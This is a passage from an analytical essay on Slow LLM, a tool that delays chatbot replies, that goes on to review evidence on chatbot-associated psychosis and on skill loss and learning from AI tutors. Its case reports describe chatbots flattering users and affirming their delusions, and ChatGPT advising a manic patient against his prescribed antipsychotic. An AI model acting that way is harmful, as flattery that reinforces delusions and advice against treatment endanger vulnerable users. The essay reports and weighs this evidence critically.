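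This is a reasonable defence of a work of art, and at least one case supports it. Caswell, who tried Slow LLM for Tom's Guide, gave up waiting and went back to searching with Google, but she wrote that the experience made her wonder whether people were getting too comfortable using AI for everything. She knew why her chatbot was slow, however. Someone who blamed OpenAI's servers would learn nothing about who profits or what they themselves had stopped doing, so the defence works much better for people who install Slow LLM themselves than for the "unwitting subjects" Lavigne has joked about.

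Flynn answers the charge that sabotage is sneaky by saying that saboteurs risk their jobs for the benefit of their fellow workers, and that the boss soon finds out. This doesn't help Lavigne much, because a person who slows the family's internet connection risks little more than an argument. Flynn also distinguishes employers from people with whom one is "interdependent", and the "loved one" on Lavigne's page clearly belongs in the second group.

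### Using Claude to slow Claude

Lavigne volunteered to 404 Media that he wrote part of Slow LLM with Claude's help, which may seem hypocritical. People who criticise AI while using it often face that accusation. In TechSpot's *Would you really give up ChatGPT to shut down data centers?* (2026), Cyrus Beschloss, who runs the survey company Verb, says of people who call themselves anti-AI that "they're using it".

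The accusation is unfair because Lavigne only hopes to make people think about their use of chatbots, and has not told everyone to stop. Flynn would also have seen no contradiction in using an employer's machinery against the employer.

The episode is harder to reconcile with Lavigne's view that chatbots make people forget what they know. He handed over part of a difficult task and could still finish it himself, which fits the usual defence of chatbots, that competent people can save time with them without losing their skills. One small program proves little either way. Lavigne had also been programming for years before chatbots could help him, whereas his students may never have had to write such a program without one.

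### The case for a fast chatbot

Many people would object to Slow LLM because they find chatbots useful, and they would see Lavigne as having broken something that works. In the Tom's Guide article *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*, Caswell notes that these users save time and find information more easily, and that deleting ChatGPT may seem to them about as realistic as deleting Google Search.

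The wasted time would add up. If Slow LLM added 25 seconds to each answer, an office worker who asked for 20 answers a day would wait about 8 extra minutes a day, or about 32 hours over 230 working days. The worker might spend some of that time thinking usefully, but would spend some of it looking at a phone.

Slow LLM also delays every use of a chatbot. A student who is copying an essay has to wait, and so does an immigrant who needs help answering her landlord's letter in a language she hardly speaks. She never had the ability to write that reply, so she isn't losing it by using a chatbot. She might learn the language faster without one, but she has to answer the landlord this week. Unlike a teacher, who can decide which exercises a student should do unaided, Slow LLM can't tell an exercise from a practical task.

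Critics could also call imposed friction paternalism, which means interfering with people's choices for their own good. Someone who adds the extension to their own browser has chosen the obstacle and can remove it in a few seconds, so the criticism doesn't apply to them. It is much more reasonable when a parent or a network administrator makes the choice for adults who would have refused.

Lavigne could answer that companies have already interfered, by making chatbots so effortless that people hand over tasks without deciding to. He would have a point, because a habit that somebody designed for profit isn't simply the user's free choice. But in the essay he goes further and dismisses the whole self that people have on their devices as the companies' creation. That reasoning would let him overrule almost any wish for convenience, even that of someone who had thought carefully and still wanted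 the quick answer. A fairer test would be whether people who know what Slow LLM does, and have tried it, choose to leave it on. Caswell didn't, but she had installed it to write about it, not to use AI less.

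## Can chatbots cause psychosis?

Psychosis is the gravest of the harms Lavigne mentions on his project page, and psychiatrists haven't settled whether chatbots can cause it. Doctors have treated people who became psychotic during weeks of intense chatbot use, but it's hard to establish whether the chatbot made them ill or whether they would have fallen ill anyway.

Most reported patients have delusions rather than hallucinations or disordered thinking, according to *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a paper on whether AI psychosis should count as a distinct condition. Some researchers therefore prefer the term "AI-associated delusions". The paper describes the delusions as more often grandiose than paranoid.

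AI psychosis does not appear in the World Health Organization's classification of diseases or the American Psychiatric Association's manual, the two systems psychiatrists use most. The American Psychological Association, the professional body for psychologists, has covered it in a magazine article, *Understanding “AI psychosis”* (2026), but keeps the term in quotation marks. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* (Hudon and Stip, 2025) calls it a "descriptive and heuristic label" and makes no causal claim. Doctors record these cases under existing diagnoses, such as bipolar disorder or unspecified psychosis.

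### Four claims in one phrase

People who say that chatbots cause psychosis may mean any of four things, and each would need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|
| A chatbot causes psychosis in a healthy person | More first episodes among heavy users with no known risk factors than among similar people who rarely use chatbots |
| It triggers psychosis in a vulnerable person | The same comparison among people already at high risk, with records showing that heavy use came before the symptoms |
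| It worsens an existing illness | Patients who deteriorate with chatbot use and improve without it, preferably in a randomised trial |
| It merely supplies the content of a delusion | Delusions about AI in people who would have been just as ill without it |

Nobody could ethically try to make healthy volunteers psychotic, so researchers can test whether chatbots cause psychosis in healthy people only by following very large numbers of them over time. A trial that asked some patients to stop using chatbots would be much easier to justify.

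The claim about content is the least alarming. Patients in earlier decades believed that radios or televisions were sending them messages, and few doctors concluded that the broadcasts had caused their illness. But a chatbot, unlike a television, will answer whatever the user asks, including questions about a delusion. Hudon and Stip think this constant, emotionally matched feedback makes chatbots different from older technologies that have featured in delusions.

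### From an editorial to the clinic

In a 2023 editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard asked whether chatbots would generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. This is a narrower question than whether they could make anyone psychotic. According to *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use LLMs, he thought the conversations might worsen delusions because they seem so realistic and because it is unclear how the technology works, which leaves room for paranoid explanations. He had no patients to report, and in Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, he describes the idea as a "gut feeling" he had after trying chatbots himself.

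By 2025 newspapers were reporting apparent cases of psychosis linked to chatbots. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) describes several. A 29-year-old mother of two came to believe that ChatGPT allowed "interdimensional communication". A 35-year-old man became fixated on an AI entity called Juliet, decided that OpenAI's executives had killed her, and died after attacking police with a knife. He had already been diagnosed with bipolar disorder and schizophrenia, so his case is relevant to whether a chatbot can worsen an illness, but not to how chatbots affect healthy users.

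Medical research took longer to appear. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* covers seven articles on AI psychosis. Six were conceptual, and one tested chatbots on invented conversations. Psychiatrists then had many theories about the condition but had published hardly any cases. Detailed case reports and searches of hospital records in Denmark and the United States followed from late 2025.

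### A man who asked ChatGPT about mania

One of the fullest accounts is *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026), by two London psychiatrists whose patient gave them a transcript of his conversation with the chatbot. He was in his thirties and had no psychiatric history. At a recreational event he took a large quantity of magic mushrooms, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. Over the next six nights he slept about five hours in total. His thoughts raced, he was unusually forward with strangers, and he believed that his brain had been rewired and perfected and that somebody should study it.

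He spent much of that week talking to ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, about the revelations he'd had on the drugs. When he asked whether he had "completed life", it answered that he had completed "Level 1 of Enlightenment". When he said he couldn't sleep, it told him he was "glowing from the inside out". It did give some sensible advice, such as to get enough sleep and not to leave his job without a plan, but it also suggested branding for spreading his revelations.

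His partner and a friend took him to an emergency department. He asked ChatGPT what mania was, and it replied that people with mania usually lose insight, while he was checking in and wanted care. This was dangerously wrong for him, since a manic person can still ask about mania. ChatGPT also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic the doctors had prescribed. He refused it and told them ChatGPT's advice had influenced him.

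The hospital detained him under the Mental Health Act. On the ward he agreed to take olanzapine, and staff wrote "no ChatGPT" into his care plan. He improved over two weeks and later completed a six-week stay at a private hospital, where he stopped taking olanzapine and continued to recover. He called the episode a "drug, music, AI, spiritual psychosis". Between the two stays he consented to keep the restriction on chatbots, unlike someone whose relative slows their computer in secret.

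Shah and Morrin think the drugs are the more likely cause and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. His recovery doesn't settle the question, because he lost access to ChatGPT at about the same time as he stopped taking drugs, started sleeping and received treatment. The transcript does show a harm, whatever started the episode. ChatGPT advised a seriously ill man against his treatment, and he trusted it and acted on the advice.

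### Patients without an obvious other cause

*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Klaus Munkholm and Østergaard, 2026) describes a Danish case that is the most relevant to the claim about healthy people. The patient, a man in his twenties, had no personal or family history of mental illness and did not use drugs. He started using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis, then turned to it for advice on self-development and deeply personal matters. After eight weeks he was severely manic. He believed he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently supported these beliefs, and he wrote to several politicians about them. Seven months after leaving hospital, he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

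Munkholm and Østergaard conclude that the case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. It makes the idea more credible, because they looked for the usual alternative explanations and found none. But bipolar disorder often begins in early adulthood, sometimes in people with no known family history, and a first manic episode may come at a stressful time such as the end of a degree. Mania also makes people talkative and full of projects. The man's growing use of ChatGPT could therefore have been an early sign of the illness as well as a cause of it.

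*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman who had worked on language models and became psychotic for the first time while using a chatbot. According to López González, in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, her brother had died three years earlier, and after a spell of sleeplessness she hoped the chatbot could digitally bring him back. The chatbot told her, "You're not crazy." Shah and Morrin, apparently summarising the same case, mention depression, anxiety and ADHD. She was bereaved and short of sleep, and she already had psychiatric diagnoses, so her case fits the claim about vulnerable people far better than the claim about healthy ones.

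Shah and Morrin also mention a patient who developed psychosis after taking bromide, reportedly because a chatbot had suggested it. Bromide can poison the brain, so the link between the chatbot and the illness is fairly clear, but it doesn't involve flattery or long conversations.

### How a conversation might feed a delusion

Most researchers who suspect that chatbots play a role in psychosis describe a loop between the user and the model. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose a version they call provisional, in which a user's existing vulnerabilities and habits combine with a model's tendency to flatter and to make things up.

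1. The user starts with ordinary tasks and comes to trust the chatbot. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* notes that reported cases often begin with practical use and move on to personal questions.
2. Something begins to feel strange or meaningful, and the user asks about it. People in a first episode of psychosis were already putting such questions to search engines before chatbots existed.
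3. The model agrees. Researchers call this habit sycophancy. It arises partly because companies train models on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to like answers that support them.
4. The model elaborates. It supplies explanations, names and plans, so a vague suspicion becomes a story with details the user hadn't thought of.
5. The conversation continues. With each new question the model also processes earlier messages, so the delusion becomes part of the material for the next answer. A product with stored memory can carry it into a new conversation as well.
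6. The user sleeps less and sees fewer people. Lack of sleep can itself bring on mania, and there is nobody around to say that the idea sounds wrong. The user then returns to the chatbot with a firmer belief.

*The Parallel Consultation* describes a similar idea, the "amplification spiral". Shah and Morrin compare it to *folie à deux*, a rare condition in which one person takes on the delusions of another. But a human companion gets tired or bored, or eventually objects. The London patient called his conversation "never-ending because the computer can always reply". Slow LLM would make him wait longer for each reply, but it wouldn't make the replies less flattering.

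*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, with no single tipping point. Compulsive use, poor sleep and withdrawal from other people may come first. These are also common early signs of psychosis and mania, whatever the cause, so any test of the loop has to consider the order of events. Someone who is awake at four in the morning because he is becoming manic can still talk to ChatGPT when most of his friends are asleep, and the record of long nightly sessions would look the same as if the sessions had kept him awake.

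### What hospital records show

Østergaard's group did the first large search of patient records, looking for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT" in the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in central Denmark. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 of them. Eleven of the 38 had delusions, and others had problems such as suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. The researchers also found 32 patients using chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

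Staff had not asked patients systematically about chatbots, so the search could find only what they happened to record. Østergaard calls the result the "tip of the iceberg". The count could also be too high, because the researchers included any case where the chatbot might have contributed, and even cases where it was only the subject of a delusion.

*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, October 2026) distinguishes these roles more carefully. The researchers searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 73 patients with a diagnosis of a psychotic disorder and a relevant mention of AI. Of these, 28 had used a chatbot in a way that seemed to worsen their psychosis, 28 had delusions about AI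 but no documented chatbot use, and 17 had used chatbots for ordinary purposes such as finding recipes.

The 28 patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded use of it are good evidence that people can have such delusions without talking to a chatbot. A delusion about ChatGPT therefore isn't enough to show that ChatGPT caused it.

Bergson and colleagues used categories devised by the psychiatrist John Torous and two co-authors to classify the 28 patients whose chatbot use seemed harmful. In 18 cases the chatbot was an "amplifier", which worsened symptoms by supporting distorted ideas. In six it was the "object" of the delusions. It was a "catalyst", bringing on symptoms in somebody previously healthy, in only three. One case fitted no category, and none fitted "coauthor", in which the user and the chatbot develop a harmful story together. The lack of "coauthor" cases is slightly surprising,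 because joint storytelling is central to the proposed loop, but doctors' notes may not record conversations in enough detail to reveal it.

Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of the 17 patients with ordinary use. But 25 of the 28 had a history of taking psychiatric medication and 24 had received outpatient treatment, so the number of first episodes doesn't necessarily mean that chatbots often make healthy people ill. At least 14 of the first-episode patients must have taken such medication, although it is unclear from the published figures whether this includes drugs prescribed for the episode itself. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, suggests in Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) that people in early psychosis are vulnerable because they are "hungry for answers" about what is happening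 to them. Her explanation fits the claims that chatbots trigger or worsen an illness, but doesn't require them to cause one in a healthy person.

The study can't show that chatbots worsened anyone's psychosis, because two raters selected the patients by judging from their notes whether this had happened. The raters agreed 86.1% of the time, so their sorting was fairly consistent, but they could both have accepted the same mistaken belief in a doctor's notes.

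Bergson and colleagues put the prevalence at 0.013%, or 28 of 215,712 patients. Most of those patients were probably receiving care for something other than psychosis. If one in 20 had a psychotic disorder, the share among psychotic patients would be about 0.26%, 20 times as high. The researchers point out that 24 of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model, in May 2024. But most cases would be expected after that date even if the model had made no difference, because more than half of the study period came after it and ChatGPT was gaining users throughout.

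*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old patient in Canada who believed that online media contained coded messages guiding him on a mission. Six weeks of antipsychotic treatment had helped him only a little. By then his time online had grown from a few hours of games and social media to most evenings alone with an AI chatbot. The delusions came before the heavy chatbot use, but that use may have kept them going. He may also have turned to the chatbot because the treatment wasn't working.

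Surveys of people outside hospital also can't separate cause from effect. Buck and Maheux surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25 in July 2025, using a standard list of early psychotic symptoms to identify those at higher risk. Among chatbot users, 22.0% of the higher-risk group used them several times a day, compared with 9.9% of the others. The higher-risk group was also more likely to regard a chatbot as a friend or therapist, but no more likely to have tried one, and their sessions weren't significantly longer. Since everyone answered only once, the survey can't show whether heavy use increased the symptoms or frightened and lonely people sought out chatbots.

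### Why half a million users don't settle it

The best-known estimate comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025): about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* cites this estimate alongside the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive had recently announced. 0.07% of 800 million is about 560,000 people a week.

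OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of worrying conversations, had outside clinicians check its definitions, and used a detection system to look for matches in real traffic. It did not examine any of the users themselves. It calls the result an initial analysis and warns that the figure may change significantly as its methods improve.

It also explains in a footnote why rare conditions are difficult to count. Suppose 100 users in a million are in a psychotic or manic crisis and the system detects 90 of them. If it also wrongly flags 6 in every 10,000 of the others, that adds about 600 people. The system would then flag about 690 people, or roughly 0.07% of users, but only 13% of those flagged would be in crisis. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI doesn't give the system's error rate. The system could also miss people, especially those who present a delusion as a business plan or a scientific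 discovery.

Even a perfect count would not show that ChatGPT had caused any of the symptoms. Roughly 3 people in 1,000 have schizophrenia, so a random group of 800 million people would include about 2.4 million with that illness alone, well above OpenAI's figure of 560,000. ChatGPT's users aren't a random group, and many people with schizophrenia have no acute symptoms in a given week, but the figure could easily be that large even if chatbots had no effect on psychosis.

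In the general population, roughly 25 people in 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder for the first time each year. At that rate, 800 million people would have 200,000 first episodes a year, or nearly 4,000 a week. Some of those people will have been talking to ChatGPT when they fell ill, simply because so many people use it. Reporters could find a steady supply of such stories even if ChatGPT caused none of the cases.

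The same arithmetic means no one can rule out a real effect. If ChatGPT raised the number of first episodes by a tenth, it would make 20,000 more people ill every year, and individual doctors would probably not notice. To detect the increase, researchers would have to compare chatbot users with similar people who don't use chatbots, or check whether psychosis became more common where chatbot use grew fastest. Neither the Danish nor the Vanderbilt study did either.

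Bergson and colleagues write that their figure of 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's estimates. Its closeness to OpenAI's 0.01% is a coincidence, because their figure is a share of patients over more than three years and OpenAI's is a share of messages.

### Do newer models still support delusions?

Researchers can write the user's messages themselves, so they can test how a model responds without endangering anyone. The tests so far suggest that newer models do better but still make mistakes.

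Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, sent three versions of ChatGPT ordinary messages and messages containing psychotic symptoms, and clinicians rated the answers blind. All three often gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate answers to the psychotic messages. According to JAMA Network's notice of the study, GPT-5 did better than the free product that most people use, but people at risk of psychosis may be disproportionately poor.

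OpenAI reports a much larger improvement. In more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, its automated graders found that an October 2025 update of GPT-5 behaved as intended 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the August version. However, OpenAI wrote both the rules and the test, and human experts found a more modest gain, with the update giving 39% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o. Judging these answers is hard even for experts, who agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time across OpenAI's mental health tests.

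Studying answers to single messages may also miss the danger if it lies in long conversations. *AI Psychosis* (2026) describes an experiment in which simulated users with a history of delusional language talked at length with GPT-5 and two smaller models. Their delusional language could increase as the conversation went on, but it increased much less when the researchers adjusted the model's replies to the user's current level of delusion. This makes the loop more believable and suggests changing what the model says as a direct remedy. But the simulated users were programs, which can't lose sleep or become ill.

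The scoping review describes tests by Yeung and colleagues in which chatbots were more likely to reinforce a delusion when the simulated user only implied it. Bergson and colleagues cite simulations in which GPT-4o did particularly badly in long conversations, while the later GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely to challenge a delusional premise. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) criticises that work for covering only five models and letting the script vary with their answers. OpenAI has since released newer models, so none of these results gives the current failure rate.

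The problem also occurs outside simulations. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026) describes an analysis of real conversations in which chatbots frequently reinforced users' delusional and even dangerous beliefs. Because the researchers chose people who had become delusional, the analysis can't show how often the same kind of flattery leaves other users unharmed.

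### The wave that never came

Torous, whose categories the Vanderbilt researchers used, directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. He says in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) that he expected a wave of patients when he read about AI psychosis in the press, but it never arrived. What doctors see in emergency departments and clinics seems to him "very different" from the news. His experience counts against an epidemic, since a psychiatrist looking for a common new cause of psychosis ought to see it.

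Doctors at Vanderbilt, by contrast, searched their records because they had noticed more patients with AI-related delusions, according to Psychiatric News. They found only 28 cases of AI psychosis in about 40 months, fewer than one a month, at a centre that treated more than 200,000 people. A psychiatrist could work there for years without seeing a case, so their experience is compatible with Torous's. Many doctors also don't ask about chatbots, and a patient who thinks ChatGPT is the only one who understands him may not mention it.

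Østergaard says he is "quite certain" that chatbots can cause delusions in people prone to mental illness, but adds that his opinion is "quite uninteresting" until somebody tests it. He doesn't think doctors should wait for proof before warning patients with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. This is sensible, because a warning has little downside and the evidence that chatbots sometimes support these patients' delusions is already good. The evidence that chatbots make healthy people psychotic is far weaker, and rests on a few cases like that of the Danish student.

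The psychiatrists in López González's article hope to learn more from chat logs. A dated log could show whether an odd idea first appeared in the user's messages or the model's, and whether the late nights began before or after the delusion, but not what would have happened without the chatbot. A trial could come closer to showing that by giving the usual treatment to patients who already use chatbots heavily and asking a random half of them to stop using chatbots for some weeks. The London patient's care plan suggests that at least some people would agree to that.

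## Do people lose skills by relying on chatbots?

Lavigne said far more about lost skills than about psychosis, and the research on skills is better. Researchers can easily test people on mathematics or programming, and can give half of them a chatbot at random without raising objections. Several trials have found that students who get their answers from a chatbot learn less. But there is hardly any direct evidence that chatbots make people lose skills they already had, which is what Lavigne believes he has seen in his students.

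People may also do worse only while using a chatbot, without having lost the skill or failed to acquire it. An accountant might paste in a wrong spreadsheet formula from Claude that she would have got right alone and could still get right tomorrow without the chatbot.

To show that people have lost a skill, researchers need to test the same people without the chatbot, before and after they come to rely on it. Researchers can find out whether learners failed to acquire a skill by teaching one group with the chatbot and another without it, then testing both groups unaided. A test taken with the chatbot still open measures only how people perform with it.

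### Doctors who found fewer growths

The best evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, an examination in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that acquired an AI detection system at the end of 2021. The system is image-analysis software rather than a chatbot, and it marks suspicious spots in the camera's picture on the doctor's screen.

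From then on, the date determined whether the system was on or off, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared unaided examinations from the three months before the system arrived with those from the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before it arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The gap stayed about the same when the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. The doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

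The drop was large for such a short time, but the AI may not have caused all of it. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the spare capacity to take more patients off their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the new patients may have differed from the earlier ones in ways that age and sex don't capture. Detection rates also fell most at the two centres where they had been highest, which can happen by chance when an unusually good period ends.

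Even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, slightly below the 28.4% they had found unaided before the system arrived, though the difference could be chance. In an earlier trial, the same device had raised detection by about a fifth, which would have meant a rate of about 34% here. Either the doctors had declined so much that the AI couldn't make up for it, or something else was reducing detection both with and without the AI. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards the first explanation. They suggest that earlier trials may have overrated such systems by comparing them with doctors whom the AI had already made worse.

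Even if the AI was responsible, the doctors may not have lost a skill in the usual sense. A doctor who has been finding adenomas for 28 years is unlikely to forget in three months what one looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the system become less motivated and focused when working without it. That focus might return within a week of removing the AI, but the researchers didn't test this. A study of similar systems by Okumura and colleagues seems to contradict theirs, since *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on it, calls the result "a reassuring signal".

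The evidence that people lose skills by relying on chatbots is mostly people's impressions. In *The Sports Car Theory of LLM Adoption*, Coldicutt (2026) writes that quite a few senior people in technology have begun to worry about their own abilities. One told her about forgetting how to do things, another thought they were losing skills, and some had started reading books and doing physical tasks offline to feel their brains work. They hadn't read the research on the subject, so they weren't simply repeating it. But Coldicutt admits that none of them has any "hard evidence". Someone whose job has changed completely in a year might also feel less capable without having forgotten anything.

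### Learning less in the first place

The evidence about learners is much firmer. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in school mathematics. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at a large high school in Turkey had four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some practised without a chatbot, some with unrestricted GPT-4, and some with a version set up to give hints but not the answer. All of them then took a test without AI.

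Students with the unrestricted chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those who worked alone, but scored 17% worse on the test, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. A drop of that size would lower a class average of 60 marks to about 50. Students who got hints solved 127% more practice problems, yet did no better on the test than those who worked alone. Practice results were therefore a poor guide to how much students had learned.

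These students hadn't lost a skill, because they were still learning the material on the test. GPT-4 also made more mistakes in mathematics than current models do, but a more accurate model wouldn't necessarily have helped them, since copying a correct answer gives a student no more practice than copying a wrong one.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found something similar among adults. They asked programmers to complete a task with Trio, a library of ready-made code that was new to them. The research came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which sells Claude and had no obvious interest in finding harm. The figures here are from Engineer's Codex, a newsletter for programmers. Half of the 52 participants had AI assistance, and they scored 4.15 points lower than the rest on a 27-point quiz afterwards, a gap of about 15% of the available marks. They typically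 finished the task in 19.5 minutes and the others in 23, a difference small enough to be chance. The quiz gap was widest for debugging, or working out why code fails, which is the skill a programmer needs to check a chatbot's work.

Goedecke's *How does AI impact skill formation?* questions whether Shen and Tamkin's study proves that AI makes people slower and dumber, as some readers concluded. The study doesn't prove this, because a quiz after one short task can't show what somebody would know after a month of using Trio at work. Shen and Tamkin also required half of the participants to use AI, whereas a programmer who wanted to learn Trio properly might have chosen not to.

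Shen and Tamkin identified six ways people worked with the AI, and in three of them the users stayed mentally engaged and still learned. This is encouraging, but with 26 people split among six groups, each group averaged only about four. Participants also chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious programmers who would have learned more anyway.

Some experiments have found clear benefits. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) had 334 university students prepare for an exam with rewards for good results. Students with an AI tutor scored 0.23 standard deviations higher than those who had only the textbook material, a gain that would lift a student from the middle of a class to about the 59th percentile. Students who could use the tutor from the start did better than those who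 had to read alone first, which is evidence against the idea that friction always helps.

Kestin and colleagues found that students in a Harvard physics course learned roughly twice as much in a lesson with a purpose-built AI tutor as in a well-designed class. They tested students immediately, so the result doesn't show how much students remembered later. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes this experiment in its review of earlier trials, along with one in Ghana where two sessions a week with a chatbot on WhatsApp raised mathematics scores considerably.

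These findings are compatible with the harm in Turkey. Practice problems are meant to make students work, and a chatbot that solves them removes that work. But a student who doesn't understand a textbook passage may learn nothing by rereading it, so a chatbot that explains the passage removes an obstacle without taking away useful practice.

### Three tutor trials with different results

Three randomised trials reported in 2026 followed students for longer. All tested whether students acquired skills or knowledge, so none can show whether AI erodes what people already know. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google and Fab AI, covers schools in Sierra Leone, and Oreopoulos and Low worked in a school district in Tennessee. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (October 2026), by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, covers a tutor at the University of Maryland.

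| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763 pupils aged 13 or older | Pupils behind in mathematics at 18 middle schools | 2,379 undergraduates in many subjects |
| Length | Eight weeks | Two school years | One semester |
| How the tutor replied | Mostly with guiding questions | With hints and questions, not answers | Directly or with guidance, as the instructor chose |
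| Who decided when to use it | Teachers, in planned lessons | Pupils, in supervised sessions | Students, in their own time |
| Effect in standard deviations | +0.26 on a mathematics test | +0.06 to +0.08 a year on a mathematics test | −0.37 on final grades, among sections of the same course |

In Sierra Leone, teachers ran the lessons. They set the aims and wrote the opening prompts, pupils worked in pairs at a shared device, and the class then discussed what it had learned. Gemini asked guiding questions in 76.4% of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2.1%. Teachers in the comparison classes had the same training but taught without Gemini. Google was testing its own product, but an outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, set the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. The true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations. Pupils who were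 already good at mathematics gained the most.

Khanmigo, the tutor in Tennessee, also withheld answers, so hints alone can't explain the better result in Sierra Leone. Pupils could open it with one click while they practised on Khan Academy, an online exercise site, in daily remedial sessions. Nearly all of them tried it, but the median pupil sent it a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. A mathematical question or a step of reasoning appeared in 14.5% of messages. Some pupils typed "idk" or asked for a joke, but most messages were bare answers or clicks on ready-made prompts.

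Test scores in Tennessee rose about as much as Oreopoulos and Low would have expected from Khan Academy without AI. Their trial was the longest of the three, but pupils used the AI tutor so little that it provides almost no evidence about the effects of relying on one. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news site, that the technology was ready for a keen student who wanted a good tutor, but that "most students don't use it that way".

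At Maryland, students consulted the tutor on their own, and about 74% of their requests were for information, explanations or solutions. Only 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work. The drop in grades would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Across all courses, including those compared with a similar course rather than the same one, the drop was 0.29 standard deviations, though this estimate is less certain. Grades fell more than twice as much for students who were the first in their families to go to university as for the others.

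This is the worst result for chatbots of the three, and the Maryland students probably used theirs most like ordinary users of ChatGPT. But grades are an imperfect measure of skill. Participation on the course website, which included quizzes and submitted assignments, fell by 0.90 standard deviations, so some students may have lost marks for work they didn't hand in rather than for things they didn't know. With only 30 instructors, chance differences in their teaching or marking could also have affected the result. *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class* (L O L G O P, 2026), a critical newsletter article, reports in its headline that grades dropped even among students who didn't use the tutor. If that is right, something besides the chatbot's effect on its users changed in the courses.

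The three trials differ most clearly in what the AI replaced. In Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are scarce, Gemini was part of a lesson that a teacher had planned. In Tennessee, the program replaced other remedial practice. At Maryland, the tutor seems to have replaced some of the ways students normally learn. Students who used it were more likely than non-users to report asking their instructors fewer course questions, and classes with the tutor participated less in online discussions.

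*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) compares the Maryland trial with another study by Liu in which teachers kept more control. In that study, Arizona teachers assigned problems on Goblins, a mathematics site with an AI tutor. Pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar pupils who used the site less or not at all. But Liu didn't assign pupils at random, so those who did more problems may simply have been keener on mathematics.

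Teachers can rely on AI too, so their presence doesn't always protect pupils' learning. FutureEd, a think tank, describes a randomised trial in which pupils became less motivated after their teachers got an AI assistant. Pupils of the weaker teachers also did worse in their final exams. Slowing the pupils' own chatbots wouldn't have helped them.

### Accepting the chatbot's answer

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) examines how people perform while using a chatbot. Shaw and Nave describe "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, in which someone deliberately gives a tool a limited task, such as calculating a sum or planning a route, and stays in charge of the reasoning.

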